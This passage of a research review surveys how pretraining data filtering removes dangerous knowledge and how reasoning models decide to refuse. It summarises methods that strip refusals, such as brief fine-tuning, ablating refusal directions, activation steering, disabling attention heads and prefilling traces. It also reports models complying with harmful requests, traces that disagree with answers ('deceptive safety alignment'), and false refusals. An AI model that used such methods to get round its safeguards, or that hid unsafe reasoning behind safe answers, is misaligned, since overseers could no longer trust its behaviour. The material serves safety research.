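A developer can also keep knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant text from its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining, and filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

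Establishing what the filtered models didn't know was harder. On the standard multiple-choice test for this subject, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored close to chance on that version.

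They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Six steps were enough to undo most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, though that fine-tuning only had to get the model to answer, not teach it a missing subject.

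A second experiment distinguishes missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models still couldn't answer the questions, but models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly began to answer them again. Unrelated text can't teach a model these facts, so the circuit-broken models must still have contained them. The same reasoning applies to the censored Qwen model after it was trained to be honest.

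If answers return after unrelated training, they were almost certainly stored in the model already. A failure to return is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be missing or the training may have failed to bring it out.

A model that lacks certain facts can also still use them when someone else supplies them. The filtered models did well on questions when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A correct answer from a model connected to a search engine may therefore be no evidence of what the model itself had learned.

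O'Brien and colleagues did not tune their models for chat, so their tests don't show what an assistant would write about a subject it had never learned. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They excluded medical tokens when pretraining models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then tuned the largest for chat and asked it common health questions. Its answers were about a quarter as coherent and relevant as those of a model trained on everything, and a tenth as likely to be correct.

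The filtered models could still produce medical words and learn to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford found that refusal training generalised better in these models than in unfiltered ones. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has an answer to withhold. If someone got past a refusal in a filtered model, the text that came out would mostly be made up.

Filtering also has limits. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that it depends on labelling enormous amounts of text accurately. *DETER* (2026) found that a filtered model with about a billion parameters could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles. Much of that improvement may have come from learning the articles' vocabulary and style, since predicting text is easier than answering questions correctly. Still, the result shows that a model can become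 fluent in a subject very soon after first seeing it.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because specialised knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while toxic language and a willingness to help with harmful requests need no precise knowledge. A capable model can likewise write some of what safety tuning withholds, such as an insult or a threatening letter, from ordinary knowledge of language, so there is no hidden fact to reveal.

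## Reasoning models: what happens before the answer begins

A reasoning model writes a trace before its answer, so it can reconsider between the first token it generates and the first token of its answer.

The reasoning trace helps to separate three views that predict much the same behaviour in an ordinary chat model. If safety tuning acts mainly on the opening of an answer, the outcome should stay open until the trace ends. If the model determines the outcome internally while it processes the request, the outcome should be detectable in its activations before the trace begins. If text mostly continues as it began, the first few sentences of the trace should determine the rest.

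### A first token that no longer refuses

*First Token Matters* (2026) converted activations from successive layers into token predictions at the start of reasoning traces, looking for the usual first words of a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry". The last layers suppressed these words in favour of others such as "Okay" and "Alright", whether or not the model went on to refuse.

A model's activations at the first token of its trace predict whether it will refuse much better than the token itself does. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tried to predict from that token whether the model would refuse or answer, using four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A classifier that saw only the word did little better than chance. A linear probe on the activations at the same token had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95.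 AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The range comes from scoring harmful and harmless requests separately, so the probe must have done more than tell the two kinds apart. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end. This favours the view that tuning changes the model's internal computation, since whether the models would refuse was largely settled before they wrote anything, without an opening apology to prompt the refusal.

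Models can also commit early to decisions unrelated to safety. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often tell from a model's activations whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Changing those activations reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

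A small study of medical language models suggests that refusal starts later. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found signs of concern about safety while the models were still reading unsafe clinical requests, including six that they went on to answer. Signs of refusal appeared at that stage in only five of the 14 requests they refused, but in all 14 once the models began to respond. This again suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. With only 20 requests, though, the study could easily have missed a weak early sign of refusal, and a trained probe may detect signals that this method does not.

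### How much the trace decides

A trace may influence an outcome even when a probe can predict it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured that influence in GPT-OSS-20B and three distilled models (trained to imitate larger models' outputs). For each of 2,446 harmful and borderline requests, they generated five traces and then five answers from each trace. They used StrongREJECT to score each answer's harmful content from 0 to 1.

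If the request alone determined the score, fixing the trace would not change how much the scores varied. If instead half of a request's traces always led to a score of 0 and the other half always led to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers and zero among answers that shared a trace. The table shows the measured averages.

| Model | Standard deviation across all answers | With the trace fixed |
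|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the variation in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B, which varied little to begin with because it refused most of the requests every time. These results are compatible with the early prediction by Ri and colleagues. Their probe's balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and answers equal weight, was 76% to 88%, so it still got a fair number of requests wrong. Many outcomes seem nearly settled before the trace, and the trace determines much of the rest.

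Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace where this happens. They sampled 32 requests for which different traces led to opposite outcomes, cut each trace after every sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. The outcome was often fixed after a single sentence in the distilled Llama model, but developed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

Rewording the first sentence could change the score even when the meaning barely changed. For one request, two openings that described the task in similar words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts. With the same openings, the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same larger model, averaged 1.00 and 0.13. Both models may have copied the larger model's association between certain openings and certain outcomes.

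The distilled models behave as autoregressive consistency predicts, except that the opening of the trace takes the place of the opening of the answer. GPT-OSS-20B fits that view less well. OpenAI had trained it to reason about safety policies in its trace, whereas the distilled models had mostly imitated finished traces, which may have taught them to produce text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide how to respond. The models also differ in size, so training may not fully explain the difference. Because the researchers chose requests on which the trace clearly mattered, the result doesn't show how often one sentence decides the outcome in general.

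### Refusal is harder to remove

Removing the refusal direction from ordinary chat models largely stopped them from refusing and did little other damage. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this with two directions for each reasoning model, one calculated at the template tokens after the request and one across the reasoning trace. The two directions were generally not very similar, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models.

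The researchers tested the removal on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. The highest and lowest average harmfulness scores afterwards both came from the distilled Llama model, which scored 0.89 with the trace direction removed and 0.29 with the direction from the end of the request removed. In the other three models, removing the direction from the end of the request worked slightly better. The models' scores on difficult reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%.

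Some of the apparent resistance came from damage to the model. Unfinished responses scored zero, and GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its responses after one removal. The responses it did finish all scored high. So refusal in these models is harder to remove without damaging the model, but low averages don't always mean the model kept refusing.

The reasoning trace may help maintain refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to make it comply. This reversed 39% of refusals when the model kept its original trace, 70% when it had no trace, and 94% when it wrote a new trace under the changed activations. When the researchers stopped changing the activations but kept the new trace, 48% of that effect remained.

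This is good evidence for two of the views, though neither explains all of the refusals alone. The activations shape the trace, as we would expect if safety tuning changes the model's internal computation. The finished trace then pushes the answer in the same direction, as autoregressive consistency predicts.

### Deliberation after the outcome is settled

If the trace were a place to reconsider, the likely outcome should sometimes change as the model writes. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per request, cut them at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, and generated eight answers from each cut trace and from the full one. They then measured how much the eight answers disagreed. If *q* is the share that refused, the score is

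4 × *q* × (1 − *q*),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace and fell further after that. For comparison, a single dissenting answer out of eight gives a score of 0.44, so most sets of answers must have been unanimous.

Agreement at the 20% mark doesn't prove that the full trace would lead to the same outcome, because all eight answers could refuse at that point and all comply later. A second test partly addresses this by comparing the majority outcome of 32 responses with thinking turned on to that of 32 with it turned off. The two majority outcomes matched for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful.

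No model handled both harmful and harmless requests better with thinking. Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, while the other three models tended to comply more with both.

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation. Ri and colleagues had three commercial models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. To test whether a switch affected the answer, the researchers generated 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the switch and 100 from the trace as it stood after.

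Models can reconsider in a trace, but they seldom do. About 74% of the changes came when the outcome was already settled, meaning at least 95% of the answers before the change went the same way. Between 71% and 92% of changes had no statistically significant effect. When a change did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction the text implied in 87% to 98% of cases.

These results support an early internal decision, but they also fit a tendency to continue as the trace began. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that the opening of the answer determines whether the model holds back content, because most of the uncertainty is gone before the answer begins.

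Adding safety reminders to the reasoning trace did little to encourage reconsideration. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, a short reminder at the start cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised false refusals from 21.2% to 49.1%. Switches between complying and refusing that affected the answer also became much rarer. The reminder seems to have served as a new opening, which the rest of the trace continued.

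### The drop just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the reverse in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to estimate, from the activations at any token, how likely the model was to refuse. In reasoning models with weak safety tuning, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request, and stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the reasoning trace. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, at the template text that closes the trace. Phi-4-Reasoning and the Qwen3 thinking models, which were safer, showed little or no drop.

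The two probes were trained to make different distinctions, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. One result suggests that the weaker models intended to refuse until just before the answer, but in the other, the outcome is settled in the first fifth of the trace. Ri and colleagues trained their probe to tell requests that a model eventually refused from requests that it answered, within the same sets of prompts. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refusals of harmful requests and normal responses to ordinary chat, so it could have scored well by recognising harmful subjects.

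A model that recognises harm but will comply anyway would then get a high score from the second probe throughout the trace, even though the first could predict compliance from the start. The second probe was also trained only on the last token of each example, so its scores in the middle of a trace may not mean the same thing as its scores at the end. The two probes therefore probably measure different signals, in which case their results don't directly conflict. Running both probes on the same traces, with refused and answered requests kept separate, would test this.

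When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. Three of the four models in the other study also refused more without thinking.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the separate units within a model's attention layers, that reduce refusal, so it is more than a quirk of the probe. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. They also fine-tuned two distilled models on only 700 safety examples, chosen because the drop was largest on them. Attack success on one set of harmful requests fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on all 40,000 examples instead brought the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%.

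This is evidence for an internal mechanism that acts just before the answer begins. Information about harm persists through the whole reasoning trace but loses its influence at that point. This somewhat supports the view that an answer's opening is special, at least in models with weak safety tuning.

### Traces and answers that disagree

A reasoning model can give a safe answer after an unsafe reasoning trace, which suggests that the answer does not simply continue the trace. For *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), five people labelled traces and answers separately. On the StrongREJECT requests, 25.2% of responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, while only 1.3% had a safe trace and an unsafe answer. Both were unsafe in 52.1% of responses.

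The 1.3% seems to conflict with the count by Mao and colleagues, in which most unsafe answers followed a trace that had identified the danger. The two studies probably use different definitions. When a model notes the danger in its trace and then works out how to help anyway, Mao and colleagues count the trace as recognition, while the other study counts it as unsafe reasoning.

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement in five open models, normally and after prefilling the trace with text leaning towards compliance. They counted a trace as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harm and used it as a reason to refuse or change course, or if a separate guard model judged the whole trace harmless. The table gives their results on 313 StrongREJECT requests, with the normal figure first and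 the prefilled one second. The DeepSeek models are distilled versions.

| Model | Traces that act on the harm | Safe answers | Trace and answer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 89.1% / 52.1% | 99.4% / 97.4% | 5.8% / 37.4% |
| DeepSeek Llama3-8B | 49.8% / 39.3% | 53.0% / 50.2% | 23.6% / 28.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen3-8B | 90.7% / 53.4% | 99.4% / 87.9% | 2.6% / 33.2% |
| DeepSeek Qwen2-14B | 65.8% / 32.9% | 61.0% / 53.7% | 26.2% / 25.6% |
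| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% / 97.8% | 100% / 98.7% | 0.0% / 1.6% |

The Gemma row counts against autoregressive consistency. After prefilling, barely half of the traces acted on the harm, yet over 97% of the answers were safe, so the model must often have switched to a safe response at the start of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* found something similar when it inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn into a harmful response. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, almost always resisted within the trace.

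Zhou and colleagues also found that activations for harmful and harmless requests were much further apart just before the answer than just before the trace. This is consistent with the early probe's result, since a small difference can be enough for a trained classifier to predict the outcome. They think the separation grows because training usually rewards only the answer, which leaves the trace largely unsupervised.

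They tested this explanation by rewarding the trace as well. Half of the reward for a harmful request came from the safety of the answer. The other half was the trace's safety score multiplied by

1 − *k*/*N*,

where *N* is the number of sentences in the trace and *k* is how many came before the first one that acted on the harm. In a 20-sentence trace, doing so after five sentences earns a factor of 0.75, and never doing so earns 0.

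In the DeepSeek Qwen3-8B model, this training raised the share of prefilled traces that acted on the harm from 53.4% to 75.1% and cut disagreement from 33.2% to 14.7%. Rewarding only the answer made slightly more answers safe (99.4% against 97.4%), but the share of traces that acted on the harm was only 57.8%, and disagreement was 29.1%. Safe behaviour appeared mainly where training had rewarded it. Experiments with late refusals found much the same in ordinary chat models.

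Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch deceptive safety alignment, but their measure does not require intent to deceive. A model that starts badly and then refuses would count as deceptive under it.

### Training recovery within the trace

A model can also learn to recover from its own unsafe reasoning. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with reinforcement learning on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. A guard model marked where each reasoning trace first became unsafe. The software stored the trace up to that point, and the model that wrote it later had to continue from there. That model earned a reward for ending with a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one.

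The stored traces came from the model's recent attempts, so the training examples changed as the model did. One comparison method, RECAP, used unsafe beginnings prepared in advance. Another used the same reinforcement learning without stored traces. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave a safe answer when unsafe reasoning of different lengths was already in place.

| Training | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | Full trace |
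|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5% | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.6% | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| RECAP | 60.4% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

The original model almost always followed an unsafe trace with an unsafe answer, as autoregressive consistency predicts. These traces came from jailbreak prompts, which may be why the model recovered much less often than those Zhou and colleagues tested on plain requests. After training, the tendency to continue unsafely no longer determined most outcomes. Longer unsafe reasoning still made recovery harder in the distilled Qwen-7B model, however, with safe answers falling from 74.8% after 50 tokens to 39.7% after a full trace.

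The safety gains came with only a small drop in Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmless XSTest requests, from 98.8% before training to 96.4% after, and its mathematics scores held steady. The model remained weaker against harder attacks, responding safely to 77.2% of one set written by experts.

The tests scored only the final answer, so a model that finished an unsafe trace and then refused would count as having recovered. Zhou and colleagues would count the same response as a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues show one trace that recovers partway through, but their success rates don't show how often this happens. The full-trace column suggests that at least some of the recovery comes at the start of the answer, since little or no reasoning is left after a full trace.

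### Evidence from commercial models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, because the experiments require access to a model's activations or the ability to cut and replace its reasoning traces. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) is a partial exception. It compared responses with reasoning on and off in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models, and found that reasoning changed each model's overall refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

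That fits the finding that reasoning rarely changes the outcome, although changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall rate. With reasoning, the open model Qwen3-32B gave fewer bare refusals, down from 18.3% to 8.9%, and more refusals with ethical explanations. The other models showed no consistent shift of this kind.

The comparison doesn't show when the commercial models' outcomes became fixed. GPT-OSS-20B may be the best available guide, since OpenAI trained it with techniques related to those behind its commercial o3 model. It was also the model whose outcomes formed gradually and whose answers were most consistent with its traces, so results from the small distilled models may overstate how much depends on the first sentence of a trace.
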